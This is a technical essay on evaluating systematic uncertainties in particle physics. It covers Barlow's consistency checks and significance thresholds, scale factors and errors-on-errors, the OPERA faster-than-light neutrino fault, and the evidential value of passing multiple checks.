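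Two more ALICE papers measure the size of the region that emits kaons. *Space-time evolution of particle emission in p–Pb collisions* (2025), which covers collisions of protons with lead nuclei, describes varying the criteria for identifying and pairing particles by up to 20 per cent and adding any shift larger than 1σΔ to the error in full. The analysts also varied the number of other collisions they mixed with each collision to build a reference sample. This purely technical choice contributed as much as 14 per cent to the error on the measured radius. *One- and three-dimensional identical charged-kaon femtoscopic correlations in Pb−Pb collisions* (2026) applies the same threshold to collisions between lead nuclei.

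*Observation of partonic flow in proton-proton and proton-nucleus collisions* (2024) uses a more elaborate version. ALICE measured how unevenly particles fly out around the beam, for several types of particle and in many intervals of momentum. A variation counted as a source of uncertainty only if it exceeded 1σ in more than a third of the intervals. Chance alone puts 32 per cent of intervals beyond 1σ, just under that threshold. With twelve independent intervals and nothing wrong, five or more will exceed 1σ about 32 per cent of the time. The rule also ignores the direction of the shifts. If all twelve intervals shifted upwards by 0.8σ, their average would be 2.8 standard deviations from zero, but the variation would count as negligible.

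Other physicists set the threshold higher. *Search for the rare decay η′→3γ* (2026) uses 2σ. The effects of changing the selection cuts were all below this threshold, so they added nothing to the error, as Barlow recommends. The search did include an uncertainty for photon detection efficiency, which differed by 1 per cent between data and simulation. The process involves four photons and the mismatch is the same for each, so the contribution was 4 per cent. This is an ordinary uncertainty evaluation, with a definite size taken from a comparison with data.

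Yero Perez's doctoral thesis, *Cross Section Measurements of Deuteron Electro-Disintegration at Very High Recoil Momenta* (2020), describes an experiment at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia that used a beam of electrons to break up deuterons (nuclei made of one proton and one neutron). In the thesis, a discrepancy below 2σΔ passes, one above 4σΔ fails and "must be added as a systematic error", and anything in between needs judgement. In practice, Yero Perez used the ratio of the discrepancy to σΔ mainly to confirm that changing the cuts had no unreasonable effect, and then neglected the shifts. This is close to Barlow's advice, although neglecting everything up to 4σΔ is lenient. The leniency mattered less here than it would elsewhere because the statistical errors were around 20 to 30 per cent.

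Barlow's paper contains the formula for σΔ but not the criterion. Barlow says that a check *surely* passes if the difference is below 1σ, whereas the criterion fails any check above 1σ, even though chance alone produces such a difference one time in three. Barlow also wants a failed check to start a search for the mistake, with an addition to the error only as a last resort. The criterion makes the addition automatic and doesn't require a search.

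The usual shortcut for σΔ, the square root of the difference between the two squared errors, can give too small a value. It is valid when one sample is a subset of the other and the larger sample gives an efficient estimate. If a new cut instead removes 10 per cent of the events and lets in the same number of different ones, both results have the same error, σ. The shortcut then gives σΔ = 0, so any shift would exceed the threshold, but the true value is √(2 × 0.1)σ, or about 0.45σ. Yero Perez warns that the ratio of the shift to σΔ can become very large when the two variances are almost the same.

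### How much chance gets past the threshold

A threshold is supposed to keep chance fluctuations out of the error. Let Z = Δ/σΔ. If nothing is wrong, Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so Z² is 1 on average. An analyst who adds every discrepancy therefore adds σΔ² per check on average. An analyst with a threshold of t adds Z²σΔ² only when |Z| > t.

Write φ(z) for the height of the bell curve at z, and Q(t) for the probability that Z is greater than t. Since the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), integrating by parts gives the average amount that survives, as a fraction of σΔ²:

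2∫ₜ^∞ z²φ(z) dz = 2[tφ(t) + Q(t)]

At t = 1, φ is 0.242 and Q is 0.159, so the fraction is 2 × (0.242 + 0.159) = 0.80. At t = 2, it is 2 × (2 × 0.054 + 0.023) = 0.26.

A 1σ threshold discards two thirds of the checks but removes only a fifth of the spurious variance. The discarded checks have the smallest discrepancies, which contribute little once squared.

A variant of the rule subtracts the expected noise. In *Study of two-photon femtoscopic correlations in Ag+Ag collisions*, Abou Yassine, Adamczewski-Musch and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of photons with the HADES detector in Darmstadt. To reduce the influence of limited statistics on the systematic uncertainty, they replaced each variation's Δ with √(Δ² − σΔ²), or with zero if Δ was smaller than σΔ. When nothing is wrong, Δ² − σΔ² averages zero, so the subtraction would remove all the spurious variance on average if negative values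 were kept. Setting them to zero leaves 0.48 of the spurious variance, which is the 0.80 left by the 1σ threshold minus the 0.32 probability of exceeding it.

Barlow considered a similar subtraction for noise in a simulated shift, and concluded that it is right on average only if some uncertainties contribute negatively. The HADES rule avoids this absurdity but introduces a bias. It works better than a plain threshold when there is a real effect. For example, if the true shift is 2σΔ, its square is 4σΔ². The HADES rule gives 4.1σΔ² on average, and the plain 1σ threshold gives 4.9σΔ².

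The table below compares the rules for the twelve checks in the earlier example, with a statistical error of 1.0 and nothing wrong. The last two columns are square roots of average squared errors.

| Rule | Share of spurious variance kept | Spurious error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add every discrepancy | 100% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Add those above 1σ | 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Subtract σΔ², set negatives to zero | 48% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
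| Add those above 2σ | 26% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Add those above 4σ | 0.1% | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Add nothing | 0% | 0 | 1.0 |

Even the 2σ threshold increases the error by a third. A 4σ threshold barely increases it, but a discrepancy that large almost certainly has a cause, and the analyst should look for it.

### A test that can remove a real uncertainty

The criterion can also make an error too small when analysts apply it to an uncertainty evaluation. They already know that the input is uncertain, so they do not need to ask whether the shift is significant.

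Abou Yassine and colleagues varied their selection cuts and also changed their correction for purity, the fraction of accepted pairs that were pairs of photons, by 20 per cent. Raising the purity by 20 per cent divides the measured correlation by 1.2, and should do the same to its statistical error. The correlation then shifts by 17 per cent of its size, while the usual formula gives a σΔ of √(1 − 1/1.2²), or 55 per cent, of the statistical error. The shift is greater than σΔ only where the correlation is at least 3.3 times its statistical error. Everywhere else the rule sets the contribution to zero, although the purity is just as uncertain there. The omitted shift is at most about half the statistical error at any one point, but it acts in the same direction at every point, so averaging over the points does not remove it.

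The formula is misleading here because the two results are the same data multiplied by different numbers. A chance fluctuation moves both results together, so there is hardly any independent noise to compare the shift with.

Yero Perez had the same problem with two corrections that depended on a theoretical model. The thesis compares the results from a model that includes interactions between the outgoing particles with those from a simpler model without them. The ratios were small, so Yero Perez set the uncertainty from the corrections to zero. With statistical errors of 20 to 30 per cent, this probably did no harm. But a choice between two models is not a random sample, and a significance test can't show that the choice is harmless. Reporting the difference between the models as a percentage of the result would have been more informative.

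### Scatter between subsets

The BaBar measurement of the D*(2010)⁺ particle shows a related rule at work on subsets of the data. Lees and colleagues wanted the particle's natural width, which is the spread in its mass that comes from its short lifetime. For each of their three ways of splitting the data, they calculated S², which is chi-squared divided by its degrees of freedom. If S² was more than 1 and they had no model to explain the variation, they assigned

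σ_sys = σ_stat√(S² − 1)

This adapts a method that the Particle Data Group, which compiles the standard tables of particle properties, uses to average results that disagree. The method makes the total error S times the statistical error, and the formula gives the part that the statistical error does not cover. If chi-squared is 18 for nine degrees of freedom, S² is 2 and the systematic uncertainty equals the statistical error.

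S² exceeds 1 by chance alone about half the time, but Lees and colleagues treated every excess as real "to be conservative". They used only three splits to limit how much this inflated the error. For nine degrees of freedom, the average of S² − 1, with negative values set to zero, is 0.18. Three splits therefore add about 0.55σ_stat² to the variance when nothing is wrong, which is a spurious error of 0.74σ_stat.

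BaBar measured the width separately for two decays of the D⁰ meson, one into two particles and the other into four. The table compares the errors from the three splits with what chance alone would typically give. All figures are in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and the measured width was about 83 keV.

| Decay | Statistical error | Error assigned from the three splits | Typical error from chance alone |
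|---|---|---|---|
| Two particles | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Four particles | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

For the two-particle decay, the added error is no larger than chance would produce. Without it, the systematic uncertainty would have been 1.0 keV instead of 1.5. The four-particle decay is less clear. Most of its added error, 1.53 keV, came from splitting the data by reconstructed mass, which implies a chi-squared of about 18. A value that high occurs by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so finding one among six tests is not very surprising. However, the ten results from this decay had a correlation of 0.56 with those from the two-particle decay, although the two decays involve different events. Ten pairs would show a correlation that strong by chance about 9 per cent of the time. There may have been a small real effect, but the evidence is weak.

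Elsewhere in the same paper, BaBar did what Barlow advises. It loosened a momentum cut, which tripled the sample, and separately widened a mass window from 10 to 30 MeV. The results were consistent with the nominal ones, and BaBar listed them as consistency checks and added nothing to the error. Barlow was one of the paper's several hundred authors, but that is little evidence of whether he approved of the rule for subsets.

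### When a pass proves little

There is a reasonable case for adding a systematic uncertainty after a check passes. Barlow's argument from inconsistency assumes that the analyst has found there is no effect, but a pass shows only that the check did not detect one. In the earlier example of a bug that shifts a result by 1.0, a check with σΔ = 2.0 and a 2σ threshold misses the bug 93 per cent of the time. A pass therefore gives the analyst almost no additional reason to trust the statistical error of 0.5.

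Quoting too small an error also does harm. If the true error is 2.0 and the analyst quotes 1.0, the quoted range contains the true value only 38 per cent of the time instead of 68. An apparent 3σ discovery then occurs by chance 13 per cent of the time instead of 0.3 per cent. Some physicists would rather lose precision than take that risk.

The heavy-ion physicists also have some reason to expect their variations to matter. In the 2023 ALICE paper, one variation raised the minimum number of measured points on a particle's track from 70 to 80. The choice of 80 is arbitrary, but if the simulation doesn't reproduce the number of points accurately, which is possible, the efficiency correction is slightly wrong. The shift then indirectly measures a real uncertainty. Even a 1σ threshold is better than adding every shift in the table.

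These are good reasons to worry about weak checks, but adding the discrepancy to the error does not solve the problem. When σΔ is 2.0, the discrepancy is mostly noise. The average of Δ² is 4 without the bug and 5 with it, so adding Δ in quadrature typically raises the error from 0.5 to 2.1 if the analysis is right and to 2.3 if it is wrong. The larger error covers the bug only because it is large enough to cover almost any mistake.

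The threshold defeats the purpose more directly. With the bug present and a threshold of 1σ, there is a 62 per cent chance that the discrepancy falls below 2.0 and adds nothing to the uncertainty. If the concern is that a noisy check can pass despite a serious mistake, the cases to worry about are small discrepancies with a large σΔ, and these are exactly the cases the threshold excludes.

It is better to strengthen the check. In the example, running both programs on the same events raises its power from 7 to 92 per cent. A pass would then be good evidence against a bug of that size, and a failure would be a reason to look for one, but neither would require a larger error bar.

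If the concern is an uncertain input, the analyst can measure that input instead. For the number of points on a track, the analyst can compare data and simulation directly. Suppose 4.0 per cent of simulated tracks have between 70 and 80 points, and 4.6 per cent of real ones do. The simulated efficiency of the cut could then be wrong by roughly 0.6 per cent, and varying the efficiency by that amount evaluates the uncertainty over a justified range. An experiment may record many millions of tracks, so this comparison can be precise even when the final result depends on a few hundred events. It also produces a single contribution to the error for that efficiency, however many cuts the analyst has tried.

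Sometimes neither remedy is available. Lees and colleagues had to choose where to end their fit, and the background under the signal had no well-established shape. Some of their fits showed signs of curvature that the background function did not describe, so the uncertainty was probably real. They moved the end point in steps of 1 MeV, found "no clear way" to turn the shifts into an uncertainty, and took the largest shift, which was 0.83 keV for the two-particle decay. The choice is defensible, but the largest shift tends to grow with the number of end points tried, even if the shifts are due only to chance.

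The analyst can instead make the judgement openly. An analyst with a statistical error of 1.0 might argue that an imperfect background could shift the result by up to 0.5 in either direction, with every value in between equally likely. By the formula for two extreme models, this contributes 1.0/√12, or 0.29, and the total error becomes 1.04. Other physicists may think 0.5 is too small, but they can see where it came from and substitute their own figure, which they can't do with an error of 1.7 built from twelve chance fluctuations.

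## What should you do when a check fails?

A failed check is evidence that something is wrong, but it rarely shows what. Barlow recommends looking for the cause first in the check, then in the analysis, then in some real effect that nobody allowed for, and then with the help of colleagues and other experiments. In the 2002 paper, adding the discrepancy to the error is the last resort.

### Looking for the mistake

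Suppose an experiment counts a certain kind of decay during June and July. After correcting for efficiency, the analyst gets 12.1 ± 0.5 decays per day. As a check, the analyst calculates the rate for each month and finds 9.4 ± 0.6 in June and 12.3 ± 0.7 in July. The difference is 2.9 ± 0.9, or 3.2σ.

The check itself is the first thing to examine. In 2025 slides, Barlow warns that it is "very often" faulty. This makes sense because analysts tend to write a check's code quickly and test it less than the main program. Here, the detector ran for 30 days in July but only 24 in June, and the check's code assumed 30 days for both. With the right number of days, the June rate is 11.8 ± 0.7 and the difference falls to 0.5 ± 1.0. The nominal analysis had used the correct total of 54 days, so its result and error stay the same.

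Now suppose the code was right and the rates were 13.6 ± 0.8 in June and 10.9 ± 0.6 in July, a difference of 2.7 ± 1.0. This time, the analyst finds that part of the detector failed on 1 July and the efficiency dropped from 0.90 to 0.72, but the main program used 0.90 throughout. Correcting this raises the July rate to 13.6 and the overall result from 12.1 ± 0.5 to 13.6 ± 0.6, a shift of three times the original error. Adding the discrepancy to the error would have given 12.1 ± 2.7, which covers the right answer but is much less useful.

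The analyst should confirm that a mistake is big enough to explain the failure. If the efficiency had dropped only to 0.88, that would account for about a tenth of the difference, and the analyst should keep looking. The analyst should also rerun the checks that passed earlier, because they were comparisons with a nominal result that was wrong.

### When June and July really differ

The same two rates could also occur with nothing broken, if the experimental hall was 8 °C warmer in July and the detector is less efficient when warm. In Barlow's 2002 example, ruler measurements come out differently after lunch, until the experimenter remembers that the afternoon is warmer and steel expands. The June and July version is from the 2025 slides, and the advice there is to correct for the temperature and then include an uncertainty for the correction.

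To make the correction, the analyst needs to know how strongly the efficiency depends on temperature. Suppose a laboratory test shows that the efficiency falls by 2.5 ± 0.5 per cent per degree. The July efficiency was then 20 ± 4 per cent lower than the June efficiency, or 0.72 ± 0.04, and the corrected result is again 13.6 ± 0.6. Varying the temperature dependence by its error of 0.5 per cent per degree shifts this result by about 0.3, so the analyst reports 13.6 ± 0.6 ± 0.3.

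The failed check has led to an uncertainty evaluation. The analyst now expects temperature to affect the result and knows how much to vary the correction. The systematic uncertainty is 0.3, the part of the effect that is still unknown, not the original difference of 2.7.

Plausible explanations are easy to find after a check fails, so the laboratory test is important. If the analyst had instead chosen the temperature dependence that made the two months agree, the months would have agreed whatever the real cause was. The analyst can also test the explanation by checking a new prediction. If temperature is responsible, warm days in June should have lower rates than cool ones.

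### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

If none of this works, Barlow advises asking colleagues and looking at what other experiments did, because the discrepancy may be "only the tip of the iceberg". The best-known recent case is a measurement by OPERA, an experiment in Italy's underground Gran Sasso laboratory that detected neutrinos sent from CERN through 730 km of rock. In September 2011, the collaboration reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an error of about 10 nanoseconds.

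Looking for impossible results is one of the checks on Barlow's list, and OPERA's measurement had failed it by six standard deviations. The physicists had already compared results from day and night, from different seasons, and from low- and high-energy neutrinos, and found no significant differences. Another concern was that CERN's pulses lasted about 10 microseconds, so nobody could tell when in a pulse a particular neutrino had set out. CERN therefore sent pulses only a few nanoseconds long. Twenty neutrinos from these pulses arrived early by 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds, which seemed to confirm the result.

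The cause was a badly connected optical fibre. It carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector's clock underground, and the poor connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. None of the checks revealed this because every neutrino's arrival time depended on the same fibre, so the delay cancelled in every comparison, whether of day with night or of long pulses with short ones. The error budget allowed only about 1 nanosecond for the fibre, which was reasonable for a properly connected one.

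The collaboration found the fault in December 2011, when it measured the fibre's delay again. A comparison with LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, confirmed it. Some cosmic-ray muons pass through both detectors, and the time they appeared to take had shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds between August 2008 and December 2011. The check worked because LVD had its own clock, which the fault did not affect. OPERA also found a smaller fault in its clock that acted in the opposite direction. After both corrections, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 ± 7.4 nanoseconds, with a further systematic uncertainty of about 8 nanoseconds. This result is consistent with the speed of light.

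OPERA published the discrepancy before it had found the fault, and asked other physicists to examine it. Adding 60 nanoseconds to the uncertainty would have made the measurement agree with relativity, and nobody would have had much reason to look at the connector.

### Why the size of the discrepancy is a poor guide

Barlow uses a calorimeter to show what can go wrong when an analyst adds a failed check to the error. The energy y depends on the recorded signal x through

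y = x + 0.3x²

The experimenter doesn't know this, and fits a straight line to calibration data between x = 0 and x = 1. Over this range, the straight line closest to x² is x − 1/6, so the fit gives

y = x + 0.3(x − 1/6) = 1.3x − 0.05

As a check, the experimenter fits each half of the range separately. The slope is 1.15 in the lower half and 1.45 in the upper half, and the measurement errors are far too small to explain the difference. The experimenter doesn't realise that the line should be a curve, and takes 0.15 as a systematic error on the slope of 1.3. This allows for an error of 0.15x in the energy.

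| Signal, x | True energy | Energy from the line | Actual error | Allowed error, 0.15x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 12.50 | 6.45 | 6.05 | 0.75 |

No single error on the slope would suit the calibration both inside and outside the calibrated range. Inside the range, the line is never wrong by more than 0.05, and the allowance is mostly too large, though very close to x = 0 it is too small unless the experimenter also adds an error for the intercept. Outside the range, the allowance is far too small. At x = 5, the energy is wrong by 6.05, about eight times the allowed 0.75.

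The experimenter can work out the missing term from the two slopes. The middles of the half-ranges are 0.5 apart, and the slope rises by 0.30 between them, or 0.6 per unit of x. A term kx² makes the slope rise by 2k per unit of x, so k must be 0.3, and the missing term is 0.3x². Once the experimenter adds it, the two halves agree, and the calibration is also right at x = 5 if the same formula still holds there.

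### The Particle Data Group's scale factor

Sometimes nobody can find the cause of the failure. This is common when physicists combine published results, because they cannot rerun the experiments. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) describes how to enlarge the error in this situation, and BaBar adapted that method for its subsets of data.

The group first calculates the usual weighted average of the N results. If chi-squared is somewhat larger than the N − 1 expected from chance, the group multiplies the error on the average by a scale factor

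S = √[χ²/(N − 1)]

and leaves the average itself unchanged. If chi-squared is no larger than N − 1, the error stays as it is.

*Errors on Errors* (Cowan, 2025), a set of slides from the same statistics school as Barlow's, gives two pairs of measurements that show why some adjustment is needed. Both pairs have the same ordinary average and error, although the two measurements in one pair disagree badly. The last three columns of the table below apply the group's formula to each pair.

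| Measurements | Ordinary average | χ² | S | Average with scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ± 1 and 11 ± 1 | 10 ± 0.71 | 2 | 1.4 | 10 ± 1.0 |
| 5 ± 1 and 15 ± 1 | 10 ± 0.71 | 50 | 7.1 | 10 ± 5.0 |

With two equally precise results, the scaled error is half the distance between them, however small the errors the experiments quoted. In practice, the Particle Data Group might not use the formula for the second pair. When chi-squared is very large, it may either give no average or make an educated guess at the error.

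An analyst who never found a cause could use the same formula on June and July. Chi-squared for the two rates, 13.6 and 10.9, is about 7, so S is about 2.7 and the result becomes 12.1 ± 1.3. The larger error is a reasonable warning to readers, since the correct answer in that example was 13.6. But the analyst who found the cause got the right value, with an error less than half as large. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, so it doesn't work for two methods applied to the same events.

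The scale factor rests on the assumption that every experiment has underestimated its error by the same factor. The group makes this assumption because it doesn't know which errors are too small, and it can mislead in several ways:

- If only one experiment is wrong, the formula penalises the good ones too, and the wrong result still pulls the average towards itself.
- If most of the experiments share a mistake and the outlier is right, the average will be close to the wrong value. The group notes that this is "not infrequent", and that deciding which data to include matters more than the choice of formula.
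- Chance alone can trigger it. The first pair in the table is only 1.4σ apart, and a gap at least that large occurs 16 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong, but the error still grows by 40 per cent. The group never reduces an error when results agree unusually well, so these increases do not average out.

Another problem is that applying the scale factor twice generally changes the average as well as the error (*Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, 2020). For example, averaging 10, 14 and 15, each with an error of 1, gives 13.0. But if one group first combines 10 and 14 into 12 ± 2, using a scale factor, and a second group then adds 15 ± 1, the average becomes 14.4.

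Unexplained disagreements between measurements are common enough to matter. *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007) reports that the Particle Data Group had enlarged the error in half of the 64 tables with three or more entries, by an average factor of 2.0. Some of these increases must have been due to chance, but chance alone would give an average factor of only about 1.4 for tables with three entries, and less for longer ones. Other fields call this factor the Birge ratio. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) reports a ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the strength of gravity.

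### Errors on errors

A more flexible approach is to treat a systematic error as an estimate with its own uncertainty. Cowan (2018), in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, proposed a model in which the analyst gives each systematic error s a relative uncertainty r. If r = 0.2, the error is uncertain by about 20 per cent.

In an ordinary fit, each measurement can have an unknown bias θ as a nuisance parameter, and its constraint term adds a penalty of (θ/s)² to chi-squared. Cowan replaces this penalty with

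(1 + 1/(2r²)) ln[1 + 2r²(θ/s)²]

For small biases, this makes little difference. With r = 0.2, a bias equal to s has a penalty of 1.04 instead of 1. But a bias of 5s has a penalty of 14.8 instead of 25, so the fit can more easily assign a large bias to an outlying measurement. This is equivalent to replacing the bell curve for the systematic error with Student's t distribution, which makes large deviations more likely.

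The formula comes from treating the square of s as a variance estimated from a limited number of measurements. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the estimated variance follows a gamma distribution, and r = 0.2 corresponds to about 13 or 14 measurements. An error based on the difference between two models corresponds to two measurements, which gives r = 0.71. Most systematic errors don't come from repeated measurements, so Cowan presents the gamma distribution as a reasonable approximation.

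Cowan tested the model on five measurements (8, 9, 10, 11 and 12), each with a statistical and a systematic error of 1.0, and then changed the 10 to 20. The table compares the results with those from the Particle Data Group's scale-factor formula.

| Method | Middle value 10 | Middle value 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10.00 ± 0.63 | 12.00 ± 0.63 |
| Ordinary average, systematic errors increased by 20% | 10.00 ± 0.70 | 12.00 ± 0.70 |
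| Scale factor | 10.00 ± 0.71 | 12.00 ± 2.12 |
| Errors on errors, r = 0.2 | 10.00 ± 0.65 | 10.75 ± 0.78 |

Increasing all the systematic errors doesn't help, because the outlier pulls the average just as far and the final error still doesn't depend on the disagreement. The scale factor increases the error but leaves the average at 12. Cowan's model moves the average most of the way back to 10 and increases the error only moderately.

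Cowan's model does better than the scale factor if the 20 is wrong. If the 20 is right and the other four experiments share a mistake, it does worse, because its average is further from 20 and its error is smaller. You can't tell from either method which experiments to believe.

The model also depends on the values of r, which usually have to come from people who know how the systematic errors were estimated. Cowan warns against adopting it only after seeing a poor fit. The model can also narrow the interval when measurements agree unusually well, and an analyst who used it only for disagreements would miss this effect. When r is large, the usual method of finding an interval can produce one that contains the true value less often than intended. In a simulated average of two measurements, nominal 68.3 per cent intervals contained the true value 63.1 per cent of the time at r = 0.5 and 56.4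 per cent at r = 1. Corrections or further simulation can reduce this shortfall.

In *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*, Canonero and Cowan (2024) extended the model to systematic errors that are partly correlated between experiments. They applied it to 15 measurements of the top quark's mass by ATLAS and CMS, which combine to give 172.51 ± 0.33 GeV. When they treated the size of each of the eight largest systematic errors as uncertain in turn, the combined mass never moved by more than 0.1 GeV. The interval widened noticeably only for the largest source, the energy scale of jets from bottom quarks, where a 50 per cent uncertainty in the systematic error made it about 10 per cent wider.

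The measurements in this combination agreed well, so Canonero and Cowan added a fictitious measurement of 174.5 GeV, with a statistical error of 0.4 GeV and a systematic error of 0.5 GeV. It disagreed with the original average by nearly 3σ. The standard method gave 172.91 ± 0.29 GeV, with a smaller error than before even though the data were less consistent. When they treated the new measurement's systematic error as uncertain, the average moved back towards the original value and the interval widened by up to 25 per cent.

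The same calculation can test how far a striking result depends on its error estimates. In his 2025 slides, Cowan applies it to the 2021 disagreement of 4.2σ between the measured magnetism of the muon and the standard theoretical prediction. The disagreement falls to 3.1σ if the theoretical error is itself uncertain by 30 per cent, and to 2.0σ if it is uncertain by 60 per cent. A newer prediction has since reduced the disagreement considerably, so caution about the theoretical error was reasonable.

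Errors on errors do not always account for a disagreement. *Errors-on-errors in xFitter* (Canonero and Cowan, 2025) applies the model to data on the structure of the proton from HERA, a former electron–proton collider in Hamburg. An ordinary fit gives a chi-squared of 1363 for 1131 degrees of freedom. Canonero and Cowan sorted the 169 sources of systematic error into "good", "bad" and "ugly", a scheme based partly on Sinervo's three classes. They gave the 12 bad ones an uncertainty of 30 per cent and the 32 ugly ones 60 per cent. In these preliminary results, the fit statistic fell to 1315, which removes only about a fifth of the excess over the degrees of freedom. The rest could come from the theory, the mathematical form of the fit, or errors classed as good.

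## How much does passing many checks prove?

Barlow accepts that nobody can prove an analysis perfect, but says it becomes more credible with every check it passes. How much more depends on how likely each check was to fail if there was a mistake, and on whether all the checks could miss the same mistake.

### Ten passes

Suppose an analyst thinks at the outset that there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious mistake. Each check has a power of 30 per cent, so it misses the mistake 70 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, the probability that n of them all miss it is 0.7ⁿ. If a sound analysis always passes, Bayes' theorem gives

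P(mistake | n passes) = (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ)/(0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8)

For ten passes, 0.7¹⁰ is 0.028, so the probability of a mistake is 0.0056/0.8056, or about 0.7 per cent. This is encouraging, given that each check alone would probably miss a mistake.

But some mistakes may be invisible to every check. If half of them are, 0.7ⁿ in the formula becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ, which never falls below 0.5. The chance of a mistake then stays above 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent, however many checks the analysis passes.

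| Checks passed | Chance of a mistake if the checks can catch any mistake | Chance if half of the possible mistakes are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 11.1% |

OPERA's loose fibre was invisible in this sense, because it made every neutrino's recorded arrival time too early by the same amount. Bailey gives another example. For LEP's first five years, nobody considered whether local trains affected the collider's measurements of the Z boson's mass. Better monitoring then showed unexpected variations in the accelerator's magnetic field. After a long investigation, physicists traced them to current that leaked from an electric railway and flowed through LEP's vacuum pipe.

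### What the calculation assumes

The 20 per cent share of mistakes that the checks can't catch is a guess, and the result depends on it. If the chance of a mistake starts at 50 per cent, passing ten checks lowers it to 2.7 per cent if the checks can catch any mistake, but only to 34 per cent if they can't catch half of them.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. With a 2σ threshold, a sound analysis fails each check 4.55 per cent of the time, so a pass is slightly weaker evidence of soundness than the formula implies. Each pass multiplies the odds of a mistake by 0.7/0.9545, or 0.73, instead of 0.70, and after ten passes the probability of a mistake is 1.1 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent.

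False alarms matter more when the checks are weak. The earlier check with σΔ = 2.0 had a power of only 7 per cent against a bug that shifted the result by 1.0. Passing ten independent checks like that would reduce the chance of the bug from 20 to 16 per cent. Passing the improved check once, with its power of 92 per cent, would reduce it from 20 to 2 per cent.

The most doubtful assumption is that the checks are independent, meaning that if there is a mistake, one check missing it does not make the next more likely to miss it too. If the ten checks are really five pairs whose members always agree, they count as five checks, and passing them all leaves a 4.0 per cent chance of a mistake. If all ten always agree, they count as one check, and the chance is 15 per cent.

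How much many passes prove depends on whether the checks miss the same mistakes, as well as on the power of each check. Suppose every check catches the same half of the possible mistakes 60 per cent of the time and never catches the other half. The average power of each check is still 30 per cent, and one pass still leaves a 15 per cent chance of a mistake. But ten passes leave an 11 per cent chance, rather than the 0.7 per cent they would leave if each check had a separate 30 per cent chance of catching any mistake.

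Checks that share a false assumption can all agree even though the result is wrong. For example, an analyst might try ten different selection cuts and correct each result with the same simulation. If the simulation overestimates every efficiency by 4 per cent, all ten results will be about 4 per cent too low, so they will agree.

Finally, the formula assumes that the analyst would have accepted a failure. Someone who keeps adjusting the cuts until all ten checks pass will get ten passes whether or not there is a mistake, so the passes leave the chance of a mistake at 20 per cent.

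### Strength and security

Staley's distinction between the strength and the security of evidence helps explain what checks add. Strength is how strongly the data support a hypothesis, given the assumptions behind the analysis. Security is how well the evidence claim would survive if one of those assumptions were false. Passing a check can make a result of 12.1 ± 0.5 more secure, but the ± 0.5 stays the same, which fits Barlow's advice to tick the box and move on.

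Staley's main example is the CDF collaboration's 1994 evidence for the top quark, the last of the six kinds of quark to be found. CDF ran three searches for events that looked like top-quark decays. It found 2, 7 and 6 events, against expected backgrounds of about 0.6, 3.1 and 2.3. The probability of such an excess by chance, for all three searches together, was 0.26 per cent, which is a measure of the evidence's strength.

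The six events in the third search depended on a program that recognised bottom quarks, which top quarks nearly always produce. A bottom quark travels a short distance before it decays, so the program looked for particle tracks that started slightly away from the collision. As a check, CDF used two other programs that did the same job differently. At least one of them also picked out five of the six events.

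To interpret this agreement, CDF had to know how often the programs would agree when the first was wrong. In a control sample, at least one of the other programs repeated the first one's mistakes about 20 per cent of the time. If all six events had been mistakes, another program would have agreed on five or more of them only about 0.16 per cent of the time. In simulated top-quark decays, the programs agreed about 75 per cent of the time, which would give agreement on five or more of six events about half the time. The check was therefore very good at detecting whether the first program was picking out the wrong events altogether, which was CDF's worry. It could not show that the bottom quarks came from top quarks, and all three programs relied on the same detector.

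Psychologists call the step with the control sample discriminant validation. It checks that the methods do not also agree when there is nothing to find. Staley complains that philosophers who write about robustness tend to neglect it. His example is a pair of particle detectors that fire together. If the second is so noisy that it fires half the time with no particle present, its agreement with the first is only weak evidence of a particle, even though the two work on completely different principles.

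Physicists sometimes compare the results of two methods without examining how far the methods are correlated. In *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness*, Karaca describes a 1967 experiment on a rare decay of the kaon. Two ways of normalising the data gave rates of 2.0 and 2.2 per 100,000 decays. The experimenters averaged them and took the result as support for a theory that predicted 1.6. They also showed that both rates were stable when they varied how they selected the data. But they did not examine the correlation between the two methods, which may partly explain why the rates agreed.

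Results that agree can also serve as back-ups for one another. If the assumptions behind one of CDF's three searches had failed, the other two would still have provided some evidence for the top quark. But the figure of 0.26 per cent depends on the assumptions of all three searches, so combining them made the figure more vulnerable to a failed assumption. Staley concludes that researchers can either combine two results into one stronger claim or use one to support the assumptions behind the other, but that doing both with the same results would be circular.

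### Severe tests

CDF's check was convincing because it would probably have failed if the program had been wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo generalizes this as the severity requirement. Data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false.

For a check, the hypothesis might be that no mistake has shifted the result upwards by 1.0 or more. The earlier discrepancies of 0.04 ± 0.20 and 0.4 ± 2.0 both pass at 0.2σ. If a mistake had shifted only the nominal result upwards by 1.0, the first check would have given a discrepancy above 0.04 more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but the second would have given one above 0.4 only 62 per cent of the time. So only the first check is a severe test of the hypothesis.

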